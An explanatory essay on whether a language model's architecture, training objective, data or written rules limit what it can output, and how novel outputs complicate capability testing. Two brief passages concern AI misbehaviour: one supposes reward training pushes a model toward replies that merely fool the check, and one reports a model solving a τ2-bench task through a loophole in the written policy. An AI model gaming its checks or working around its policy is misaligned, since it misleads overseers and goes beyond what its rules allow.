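# Whether a learned model's specification limits its outputs, and what novel outputs mean for capability evaluation

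## What specification, output and novelty mean here

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from its parameters, a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts using data. Programmers write the procedure but do not write out the behaviour. Large language models, which take in text and produce more text, are the best-known kind.

People conflate two disputes about learned models. The first is whether the things that determine a model, such as its training data, also limit what it can output. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2021) traces this worry back to 1842, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computing machine had "no pretensions to originate anything". The second is how much tests reveal when a system produces something nobody foresaw, since testers usually write their tasks and scoring rules before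 they see what the system does with them. Some of the disagreement arises because "specification", "limit" and "new" each have several senses.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It takes the tokens so far and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this one comes next. After "Your flight has been", a model might give 0.6 to "booked", 0.2 to "cancelled" and 0.1 to "changed", and spread the last 0.1 over tens of thousands of other tokens. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

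p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

This identity is exact. Tewari (2025) explains in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* that the approximation comes from the neural network that supplies the factors and from the context window, the finite stretch of earlier text that the network can use.

A sampling rule then uses the probabilities to choose an output one token at a time. After each choice, the model computes the next set of probabilities from the text so far, including the new token. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "booked". Top-k sampling keeps a set number of the most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. If it keeps two here, "booked" rises to 0.75 and "cancelled" to 0.25, and "changed" can no longer be chosen. Nucleus sampling keeps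 the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen total.

During training the network always continues real text, but in use it continues text it has generated itself. Tewari warns that this mismatch can degrade the result. It is also one way ordinary sampling can produce text unlike anything in the training data, since a single odd token early on can change what follows.

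Training usually has two stages. The first, pretraining, runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that came next. Formally, it minimises the average of −log p(next token | earlier tokens). This produces a base model. The pretraining objective rewards truth or usefulness only as far as they help to predict text.

Reinforcement learning changes what counts as success. In Franceschelli and Musolesi's description of how it applies to text, the tokens so far are the state, the choice of the next token is the action, and a score for the result is the reward. In the variant that matters most for mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check supplies the score, such as by running a program against tests. Training then raises the probability of the choices that led to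 high-scoring attempts. Unlike pretraining, this requires no human examples of good answers. Researchers dispute whether it adds abilities or brings out ones that the base model already had. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report, capability improvements increasingly centre on post-training, which covers refinements after the initial training, including reinforcement learning.

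### Four things people call a specification

Suppose an airline uses a language model to answer customers. A passenger wants a change that the fare rules seem to forbid, and the only helpful reply involves an unusual sequence of two steps, each of which the rules allow. Whether the model's specification prevents that reply depends on which specification we mean.

The specification could be the architecture and sampling rule. If the fare rules are too long for the context window, the part that doesn't fit cannot influence the reply. If the system uses top-k sampling and one wording of the helpful reply needs a token that ranks below the cut-off, the system cannot produce that wording, however often the passenger asks.

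The training objective affects how probable each reply is. A base model gives high probability to whatever airline staff tend to write when a customer asks for a change, which may well be a polite refusal. If the developers then train it with a reward for every completed change, probability moves towards any reply that gets a change through, including ones that merely fool the check.

The training data may contain no text that shows this two-step route. That probably makes the reply less likely, but it does not by itself make the probability zero, and other texts about combining permitted steps could raise it.

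The last kind of specification is a set of written behaviour rules, such as a policy document that the airline gives the model. These rules limit outputs through their meaning. A model may break them, and a model that follows them to the letter may still do something their author never considered. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a real case similar to the invented airline example. The company's model Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking task from τ2-bench, a test in which a second model plays the customer, by using a loophole in the written policy. The test marked this as a failure, though Anthropic judged that the customer got a better solution.

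The four also require different evidence. A claim about the sampling rule requires a proof. Testing a claim about data requires searching the training set and usually running an experiment as well. Testing a claim about written rules requires reading the rules and then observing what the system does under them.

### Impossible, improbable, unreliable

The word "limit" is also ambiguous. In the strictest sense, a model is limited only if some outputs have a probability of exactly zero. The set of outputs with a probability above zero is the model's support. The usual last step in a language model, a function called softmax, gives every token a probability above zero (ignoring the rounding of very small numbers), so under plain random sampling the support contains every sequence of tokens up to the length limit. This is a weak property, because a machine that picks tokens uniformly at random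 has it too.

A more useful sense of "limit" concerns outputs that are possible but too improbable to turn up in any number of samples that somebody could afford. If an output has probability p in a single sample, and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in k samples is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In the weakest sense of "limit", a model can produce an output, but not reliably. Anthropic uses two measures to distinguish occasional success from reliable success. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. With p = 0.001 and k = 1,000, pass@k is 63%. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only 42% of the time.

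| Probability in one sample | Seen at least once in 1,000 samples | Seen at least once in 1,000,000 samples | Seen in every one of 10 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 63% | practically 100% | practically 0 |
| 0.75 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 5.6% |

The formula's result depends on what p refers to. If a model writes a 1,000-token proof and gives each token a probability of 0.9, the probability of that exact text is 0.9 to the power 1,000, or about 2 in 10^46, and no feasible amount of sampling is likely to produce it again. But a vast number of other texts make the same argument in different words, and the probability of producing any one of them may be quite high. The tiny probability of one particular string therefore doesn't prove that the model could not have found the idea. For that question,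 p has to be the probability of producing any text that expresses the idea.

A run of failures doesn't show whether a model cannot produce an output or only rarely does. If the probability of success on each sample is 0.001, a tester who takes 100 samples has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, which is also what they would see if the probability were zero. Anthropic warns from its own testing that when the strongest models fail all 100 attempts at a task, the task is most often broken.

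### Kinds of novelty

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. Most of the vocabulary in this area comes from her work in cognitive science. She distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative (P-creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative (H-creative) if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Although Shakespeare had the idea first, the girl's remark is still imaginative, unless an adult had been giving her the parts of the comparison during the conversation.

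A learned model's output is usually called novel if it is absent from the training data, which is the nearest counterpart to "new to the producer". A theorem missing from the training data may still have been published in a journal fifty years ago, so it would be new for the model but not for mathematics. A prompt can also supply part of the idea, as the adult does in Boden's example.

Boden also distinguishes three ways in which new ideas arise. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares the atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity means finding new ideas within a "conceptual space", an established style of thinking such as the sonnet or a branch of chemistry. These spaces vary in size. Players have made every possible move in noughts and crosses many times over, but nobody will exhaust chess. Transformational creativity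 changes the space itself. The standard example, from *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009), is Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, which required him to drop the assumption that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms.

Language model researchers have adopted this scheme. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns the three kinds into three search operations: changing the source from which a solution takes its structure, changing the candidate solution while keeping the rules, and changing the rules about which solutions are admissible. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies AlphaGo's move 37 as exploration because it stayed within the rules of Go, and lists relativity, the sun-centred solar system and non-Euclidean geometry as transformations.

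Boden concedes that the border between exploration and transformation is not sharp. Any rule change, however trivial, permits structures that were impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental. Critics have argued that transformation is just exploration at a higher level. Boden replies that transformation changes at least one of the initial rules, whereas exploration changes none.

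For language models, the difficulty is deciding which rules define the space. If the space is all token sequences, every output is exploration by definition and none can be transformational. If the space is organic chemistry as chemists understood it before Kekulé, a sentence proposing a ring structure does transform it, even though that sentence is also just another token sequence. Anyone who argues that a model "cannot leave its space" therefore needs to say which space they mean, and the second kind is more relevant to whether a model could contribute to science.

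*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) argues more broadly that Boden built her scheme around a human creator and that it fits AI poorly. An AI system may lack intentions, may be incapable of surprising itself, and produces work too quickly to fit the idea of transformation as rare and effortful. This objection seems right about credit for creativity, but it has less force when we ask only whether a given output is new, because that question doesn't require deciding anything about the producer's inner life. In 2009, Boden thought combination was the hardest of her three kinds of creativity for computers, because no system had the world knowledge needed to tell an apt pairing from a pointless one. That judgement is more clearly dated, since language models now train on a good part of what people have written.

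Novel outputs can also be classified, independently of Boden's three kinds, by whether the new thing is a sentence, a method or a concept. New sentences are easy to produce. If only ten tokens are plausible at each step, there are 10^20 possible sentences of twenty tokens, far more than any training set could hold, so a model that writes at length will write sentences nobody has written before. A new method is harder to produce. It might apply a known tool from one branch of mathematics to a problem in another, so that only the combination is new. A new concept, such as the ring molecule or a geometry in which parallel lines behave differently, lets people state things they could not state before.

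Novelty gets harder to check in the same order. A text search can show that a sentence is new, but checking whether a method is new takes specialists who know the literature. People may take years to recognize a new concept. Boden gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands.

### The vocabulary of testing

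A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The harness is the software around the model during a test, which sets its prompts, tools, memory and budget of time or computation. A score measures the performance of the model and the harness together.

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model to show what it can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It warns that weak elicitation hides abilities a model has, and that testers overstate a model's abilities when they tune their prompts on the same items they later report results on. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which differences in elicitation changed results on certain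 tasks much more than differences between model versions did.

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires both that the top models are statistically indistinguishable and that their scores approach the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls this stagnation, which a better model may end. Its index divides the gap between the best and the fifth-best score by the statistical uncertainty of that gap, and by this measure nearly half of 60 language benchmarks show saturation. Changing how strongly the number of test items counts hardly moved the ranking of benchmarks, but fewer than one in four stayed in the same band of the index, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. The index also measures only how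 tightly the top scores cluster, so it can be high even on a benchmark where every model still does badly.

Testers can only sample a language model's outputs, because the model gives some probability to practically every output. If its specification, in any of the four senses, set a known boundary around those outputs, testers could list what lies inside and check it. When a model fails a test, the output may be impossible or rare, the elicitation may have been poor, or the scoring rule may not have recognised a good answer. According to the checklist in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), designers should also acknowledge that passing does not guarantee safety against untested or emergent risks.

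Whether a test can detect a novel answer also depends on its format. A multiple-choice question does not allow answers its author did not think of. Open-ended tasks allow them, but a person, or another model using a written marking guide, has to recognize when such an answer is correct.

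## The view that a model can only recombine its training material

Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine does not originate anything is narrower than people usually think. She published it in 1843, in her notes to a translation of an 1842 article on Babbage's design (reproduced in the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology). She then wrote, "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform," but she did not think that people had to know the results beforehand. In an earlier note, she wrote that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided that we know the series of operations. She added that people could even invent arbitrary laws for a series and obtain numbers they would not otherwise have thought of, though she doubted that this would have much practical use.

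So Lovelace accepts that a machine can produce new results but insists that the method comes from a person. Alan Turing's later reply, that machines often surprised him, therefore doesn't fully answer her point. Her premise, read literally, fails for a learned model because nobody specifies the model's operations step by step. People who make the objection today therefore point to the training data instead of the operator's instructions. They argue that people wrote the data, so whatever is good in the output came from people too.

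### The argument from fixed rules

Another version starts from Boden's account of transformational creativity, in which a radically original idea, such as Kekulé's benzene ring, is one that the field's existing rules could not have produced. A program's own rules are fixed, and it can output only what they generate. It seems to follow that no program can have a radically original idea.

Boden rejected this conclusion, arguing that a program may contain rules for changing its rules. The usual example is a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes its own rules, keeps the variants that perform best, and repeats. The procedure for making the changes stays fixed, but a program can obey its code and parameters while its output breaks an assumption of chemistry. If a fixed procedure ruled out originality, people would be incapable of it too, provided their brains follow fixed physical laws.

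The argument from fixed rules therefore does not prove that novel output is impossible. A harder question is why a model that learned by imitation would produce a good rule-breaking sentence rather than one of the many bad ones.

### Sutton's argument from evaluation

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, concentrates on that question in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded talk from 2026. His target is generative AI, by which he means systems, including language, image and video models, that learn from many examples and then produce similar things.

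Sutton begins with an old joke about a reviewer who calls a paper both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He thinks this describes generative AI accurately. Whenever such a system makes a choice, it can follow the training data, which gives good output because people or reality supplied the data, or it can vary at random, which gives novelty. He says the output can therefore be novel or good, but never both. When somebody asks a factual question, we call the novel part a hallucination.

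In the second half of his argument, Sutton says discovery requires three steps: variation (trying different possibilities), evaluation (finding out which ones work) and selective retention (keeping the best). Natural selection, the scientific method, combinatorial search and reinforcement learning all work this way. A generative model produces variation by sampling at random. But it was trained by supervised learning, from examples of the desired output, and Sutton says this leaves it no way to evaluate what it generates while it is running. Without evaluation, it has no basis for choosing what to keep, so a valuable novelty may appear, but it "flickers away and is lost".

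Sutton exempts any system that adds the missing step of evaluation. A person who generates twenty pictures and keeps the best one has made a discovery together with the model. Evaluation can also come from a clear goal, such as checkmate, a valid proof or a high reward. Sutton cites AlphaGo, AlphaProof, AlphaFold and Claude Code among the systems that have found things both novel and good, and he concedes that some language models now go beyond generative AI in his sense. The Decoder's news report on the talk, *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, lists search, verifiers, tools and reinforcement learning among the additions that can make a language model part of a discovery system. It also notes that nobody knows how far this extends beyond games, programming and other tasks with clear tests.

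The claim about discovery seems stronger to me than the claim about outputs. Sutton himself says that useful variation is always partly informed and partly blind, since a good scientist doesn't pick theories at random. Sampling from a language model fits that description, because the learned probabilities rule out most nonsense in practice and the choice among what remains is random. Nothing in this prevents an output from being both new and good. On Sutton's account, the model lacks a way to tell such an output from the others. Its own probabilities are a poor substitute, because they measure how typical a text is, and a brilliant idea and a silly one can both be improbable.

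AlphaFold is also an awkward fit for Sutton's list, because it learned to predict the shapes of proteins largely from known structures, which is supervised learning. If its predictions for unfamiliar proteins count as discoveries, then learning from examples can take a system further than the joke suggests. Sutton could answer that biologists supplied the evaluation, but anyone who checks a language model's output could say they do the same.

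In terms of a model's specification, Sutton's argument is about the training objective. It applies most directly to a base model whose output is sampled once and accepted without checking. It applies much less to a model later trained with reinforcement learning, although researchers dispute how much that training adds.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and hyperpolation

People who hold the recombination view often say that models "only interpolate". In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the phrase a precise meaning and adds a third category, hyperpolation.

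Suppose we know a function's value at the points (1, 1), (2, 1) and (4, 1), which all lie on one horizontal line, and we want to predict its value at a new point. Ord classifies the new point by whether we can write it as a weighted sum of the known points, with weights that add up to 1. If we can do this without negative weights, the point is in the convex hull of the data, which here is the segment from (1, 1) to (4, 1), and the prediction is interpolation. If we need a negative weight, the point is outside the convex hull but still in the affine hull, which here is the whole line, and the prediction is extrapolation. If no such weights exist, the point is off the line, and Ord calls the prediction hyperpolation.

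| New location | As a weighted sum of known locations | Kind of prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1) | ½ × (2, 1) + ½ × (4, 1) | Interpolation |
| (6, 1) | 2 × (4, 1) − 1 × (2, 1) | Extrapolation |
| (3, 4) | None, since every such sum has second coordinate 1 | Hyperpolation |

Ord's examples show that hyperpolation is sometimes reasonable, even though the data contain no variation in the new direction. Suppose the known values lie along the line y = 1 and fit the curve √(x² + 1), a hyperbola. If we assume that y makes no difference, we predict √10, or about 3.2, at (3, 4). But the curve is also a slice of the cone √(x² + y²), which gives exactly 5 at that point. Both fit the data perfectly. Ord prefers the cone because it lacks the unexplained constant 1 and so is simpler than the curve. He compares this to seeing a hyperbolic patch of lamplight on a wall and working out the cone of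 light that fills the room.

Ord suggests that current models are limited in creativity because they hyperpolate badly, meaning they tend to fail on inputs away from the region where their training data lie. He thinks works such as Duchamp's *Fountain* and ideas such as quantum mechanics lay in directions that no earlier work had explored. As evidence of the models' limits, he pointed to their apparent lack of new mathematical or scientific results. That observation was fair in 2024, but it no longer holds after the mathematical results of 2026.

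He also describes an exception, in which models turn a photograph into a short video. This requires predicting pixels at later times from an image that has no extent in time. The models can do this because each training example paired an image with its continuation. They have learned to hyperpolate images, presumably by interpolating and extrapolating among these examples. So the same output can be hyperpolation relative to the prompt and interpolation relative to the training data.

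Ord's discussion of evolution brings his argument close to Sutton's. He asks how evolution could specify a radically new organism, and how that organism could then be tested. Mutation can specify it, because changes to DNA can in principle reach any sequence, and the environment tests whether it is any good. A language model has a counterpart to mutation, since plain random sampling gives every token sequence some probability, but it has no built-in counterpart to the environment.

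### The reply from high dimensions

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, deny that models succeed by interpolating. They use the same convex-hull definition and argue, from theory and experiments, that a new example almost surely falls outside the hull of any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions. Ordinary images have many thousands of dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel, so a model that classifies new photographs correctly is extrapolating by this definition.

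This happens because, in many dimensions, most of a shape's volume is close to its surface. In a two-dimensional disc, about 10% of the area lies in the outer 5% of the radius. In a 100-dimensional ball, the share is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. New points therefore tend to land near the edge, outside the hull of any practical number of training points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the example of points on a curved boundary, where each point lies outside the hull of all the others even in two dimensions. When there are more dimensions than training points, the hull is flat in some directions, like a triangle in three-dimensional space. A new point then has practically no chance of lying in it, and *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull test "ultimately useless" in that case.

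This defeats the inference from "models interpolate" to "models cannot go beyond their data", at least when we measure interpolation in the raw input. It doesn't show that models are creative. A photograph of a cat that differs only by slight noise from a training photograph also counts as extrapolation, so the label doesn't separate easy cases from hard ones. Balestriero and colleagues also question whether the definition is a useful indicator of how well a model generalises. Ord's third category, hyperpolation, has a similar problem. A thousand points span at most 999 dimensions, so in a 10,000-dimensional space nearly every new input would count as hyperpolation. To avoid this, Ord has to measure novelty relative to the manifold, the curved, lower-dimensional region where natural data lie.

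The answer also depends on the space we choose. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) examined the activity of networks' last hidden layer, just before the output. He used a second network to compress this activity to the few dimensions it occupied. In that space, most test examples fell inside the hull of the training examples, and better models had lower-dimensional spaces. So the same network can extrapolate in pixel space and interpolate in its internal space. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that being inside the hull did not seem to be the relevant criterion. I think the right conclusion from the whole exchange is that a hull is a poor test of whether an idea is new, and that the recombination view needs evidence about actual outputs.

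### Copying and novelty in generated text

The crudest form of the view is that language models repeat passages they have seen. *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four models that are now very old. Three learned from 103 million words of Wikipedia, and the fourth, GPT-2, learned from 7.7 billion words of web pages. The researchers gave each model 1,000 opening passages, had it write roughly 1,000 words after each, and searched the training data for every sequence of words in its output. For comparison, they ran the same search on the human text that originally followed each opening.

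| What was new | Human text | Model text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-word sequences (Wikipedia models) | 6% | 2–3% |
| Three-word sequences (Wikipedia models) | 31% | 17–22% |
| Grammatical structure of whole sentences (GPT-2) | 65% | 67% |

The models' two- and three-word sequences were less often novel than people's. Their sequences longer than six words were more often novel, and fewer than 5% of their ten-word sequences were copies. They occasionally copied long passages, and GPT-2 several times reproduced a training passage of more than 1,000 words. Copied sequences of 100 words had appeared in the training data more than ten times on average, whereas a typical sequence of that length appeared once.

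GPT-2 also coined words, such as "IKEA-ness", and 96% of them were well formed, compared with 99% of the new words in human text. But McCoy and colleagues judged the meaning of 7% clearly unsuitable in context, compared with 0.1% for people. In one case, GPT-2 wrote that you could be knocked out in the optional "no-knockout" version of something.

They also found that every change to the sampling rule that made the text more novel lowered its quality, measured by how well another model predicted it. This resembles Sutton's joke, but with a suitable sampling rule, GPT-2 came close to human web text on novelty and quality together. The Wikipedia models did not match human Wikipedia text. The quality measure is also crude, because it penalises anything unusual, including good writing.

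These results rule out wholesale copying as a general account, even for weak models. They are compatible with recombination, and McCoy and colleagues describe the models as combining familiar parts in new ways. How much this limits a model depends on what recombination can achieve. Some historians and psychologists of science argue that nearly all major discoveries were combinations of existing ideas. If they are right, saying that a model only recombines is a weak criticism. The stronger criticism is that models produce little of use by recombining.

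### The trade-off between novelty and usefulness

In *Combinatorial Creativity* (2025), Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues built an artificial task to measure this. They represented concepts as points in a network and relations between them as labelled links. A language model learned the individual links during training. At test time it received two distant concepts and had to write from memory a path connecting them that used certain labels and avoided others. Many paths could be correct.

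They scored the novelty of a path as

novelty = a × (number of links) + b × (average surprise of the labels)

where a and b are set weights and a rare label is more surprising than a common one. A path that broke any requirement had a usefulness of zero. Otherwise its usefulness rose with the number of requirements it satisfied. The creativity score was the average of novelty multiplied by usefulness, so a wild path that broke the requirements earned nothing.

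Schapiro and colleagues trained models with about 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. Larger models scored higher overall, but at all three sizes novelty fell as the number of requirements rose, and this trade-off did not improve with size. Small models mostly erred by inventing links or concepts that did not exist. At 100 million parameters, such inventions fell sharply and invalid paths became almost as common. The researchers suggest that the trade-off might explain why language models propose novel research ideas that turn out to be impractical, and they doubt the long-term creative potential of language models in their current form.

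I put little weight on that last step, because the largest model was far smaller than current systems, the data were artificial, and the models had no feedback of the kind Sutton describes. The trade-off also may not be a defect of language models. Each added requirement only removes permitted paths, so it can lower the novelty available even to a perfect solver. Schapiro and colleagues cite earlier mathematical work that derives a similar limit for combinational creativity in general. If the limit is general, it also applies to people.

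### Similar answers across models

A model can produce text that is absent from its training data and still give everyone the same answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as asking for a slogan or a story. They selected 100 of these and drew 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they studied in detail. They compared the responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A similarity near 1 means that two texts are very close in meaning.

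Within a single model, the average similarity between responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company returned an identical motto for a self-help page. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most responses described it as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore provide less variety than people expect.

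Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-analysed this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found it weaker. The original baseline was the similarity between responses to unrelated requests, about 0.11, which any two sensible answers to the same question will exceed. They instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

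They also rejected the description of the time metaphors as two clusters. In responses from 43 of the original models, 90% compared time to a river and only 3% to weaving, and there were many rare alternatives. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested. The responses are still very concentrated, but they show that other metaphors are improbable rather than impossible. In the critics' own collection of 750 responses, 2.9% compared time to a glacier. A random sample of 50 responses from a large pool with that share would have about a 77% chance of including at least one glacier.

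Changing the prompt also helped somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for a metaphor from a poet known for startling imagery, or told the model to avoid what most models would write, the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not establish whether the responses were as good.

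Neither study shows whether models are less varied than people, because neither has a matched set of human answers. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with online workers but suspected that most submissions came from language models.

Jiang and colleagues also tested automatic judges, including the reward models that developers use to score responses during later training. They collected 25 human ratings for each response. The judges' scores matched the human ratings less closely when responses were similar in quality or when the raters disagreed about them. Some of that drop is statistical, since small differences in quality are harder to rank. But the drop matters for Sutton's remedy, because adding an evaluation step helps with discovery only if the evaluator can recognize a good answer that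 is unusual.

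## The view that fixed rules set no useful limit on results

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered Lovelace by saying that machines often took him by surprise. He thought people who denied this were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. That assumption is false. Every chess player knows the rules, which determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer. Similarly, an engineer can write every instruction in a program and still have to run it to find out what it does.

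Surprise is an odd measure of originality, though, because it depends on the observer. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* calls Turing's switch from originating to surprising "peculiar" and notes that he also had a different answer, that a machine might learn. Turing imagined someone putting an idea into a machine. The machine might respond briefly and then go quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer, or it might behave like an atomic pile above its critical size, where a single incoming neutron starts a disturbance that keeps growing. He asked whether any machine could respond in the second way.

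### Outcomes that nobody can read off the rules

John Conway's Game of Life shows how different results can be from the rules that produce them. It runs on an infinite grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. Nothing is random, so the starting pattern determines every later pattern.

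Some patterns in Conway's Game of Life are easy to predict. Three live cells in a row alternate forever between horizontal and vertical, so anyone can work out how they will look after a million steps. The five-cell R-pentomino, by contrast, grows, breaks up and sends out gliders, which are small patterns that move diagonally across the grid, and it takes 1,103 steps to settle down. People found that number by running the game, not by studying the rules.

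Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gave this kind of outcome its name. As *Strengthening Weak Emergence* summarises his definition, a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if we cannot derive it from the starting state and the rules except by simulation, that is, by working through the steps. (People also use "emergent" for abilities that appear as models get larger, which is a separate idea.)

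Bedau meant this as a fact about the system itself. Some philosophers object that "cannot derive" only describes what people can work out. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if truths about it are unexpected given the small-scale principles. Gliders could stop being emergent under this definition once everyone got used to them, whereas under Bedau's a result stays emergent for as long as no shortcut to it exists.

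The same gap between determining an output and predicting it exists for language models. Under greedy decoding, the parameters and the prompt completely determine the reply, but in general nobody knows how to find the reply without doing the network's arithmetic. This unpredictability alone doesn't show that a model has discovered anything, since a random-number generator also produces digits that nobody foresees.

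### What a fixed program can add

The best mathematical argument on Lovelace's side comes from algorithmic information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

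K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on x or f. To see why, take the shortest program for x and the shortest program for f, and add a few instructions that feed the result of one into the other. The combination prints f(x). For a fixed f, K(f) is a constant too, so a fixed program cannot add more than a constant amount of algorithmic information to its input, however long it runs.

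For a language model, let f be the software that trains and runs the model, and let x be the training data, the prompt and any random numbers. The model's output can contain at most a constant amount more algorithmic information than x, and better training can't remove this limit.

But Kolmogorov complexity is a strange measure of what we usually mean by learning something. If a theorem has a proof, a short program can find one by checking all possible proofs, shortest first. By this measure, a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture adds almost nothing, because the proof the program finds has barely more complexity than the statement of the theorem, even if the search would outlast the universe.

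*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces this oddity to the assumption that the learner has unlimited computing power. Its example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone. The rules and the training procedure are short, yet the trained network plays at a superhuman level and takes megabytes to store. Kolmogorov complexity counts almost none of what it learned as information.

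Their alternative, epiplexity, measures the structure that a learner can extract from data X within a time limit T. The learner may use any program P that assigns probabilities to the data and finishes in time. It chooses the program that minimises

(length of P in bits) + (average of log₂ 1/P(X))

The second term is the number of bits needed to record the data using P's predictions, so better predictions make it smaller. The length of the winning program is the data's epiplexity, and the second term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to this learner. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a tiny one that gives every sequence the same probability. A simple repeating pattern also has almost none, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Data have high epiplexity only if a long, detailed program predicts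 them much better than a short one does.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata, one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. For each of three rules, they generated random starting rows of 64 cells, applied the rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

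| Rule | Progress during training | Random content | Epiplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | Quickly reached the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | None | High | Low |
| 54 | Slow but continuing | Medium | High |

Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left-hand neighbour, so 48 steps just move the row 48 places to the right, which is easy to learn. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the models learned nothing. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide in regular ways, and the models kept improving as they trained. Eight bits are enough to specify any of the 256 rules, so all three add only a small constant to the algorithmic information in the starting rows, yet only rule 54 gave the models much to learn.

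In a second experiment with rule 54, one model predicted the final row directly and another worked through the intermediate rows. With little compute, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as its compute budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped. Finzi and colleagues think the step-by-step model had probably learned to apply the short rule repeatedly. Only a learner without enough compute to simulate every step has to learn about gliders.

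The formal results are more modest. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, the researchers prove that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, a very slow rate. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets their own definition of emergence, and they warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure in the data will help with any particular task. But they do show that the information bound is a poor argument against novelty, because it relies on the assumption, which Turing rejected, that anyone who knows the rules already knows their consequences.

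### Whether human authors are a ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, disputes a different limit, the idea that language models can at best match people because they learn largely from human writing and so imitate it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that this misdescribes the training objective, which rewards predicting what a particular person wrote next. (GPT is OpenAI's family of language models.) He points out that predicting the text can take more skill than writing it did.

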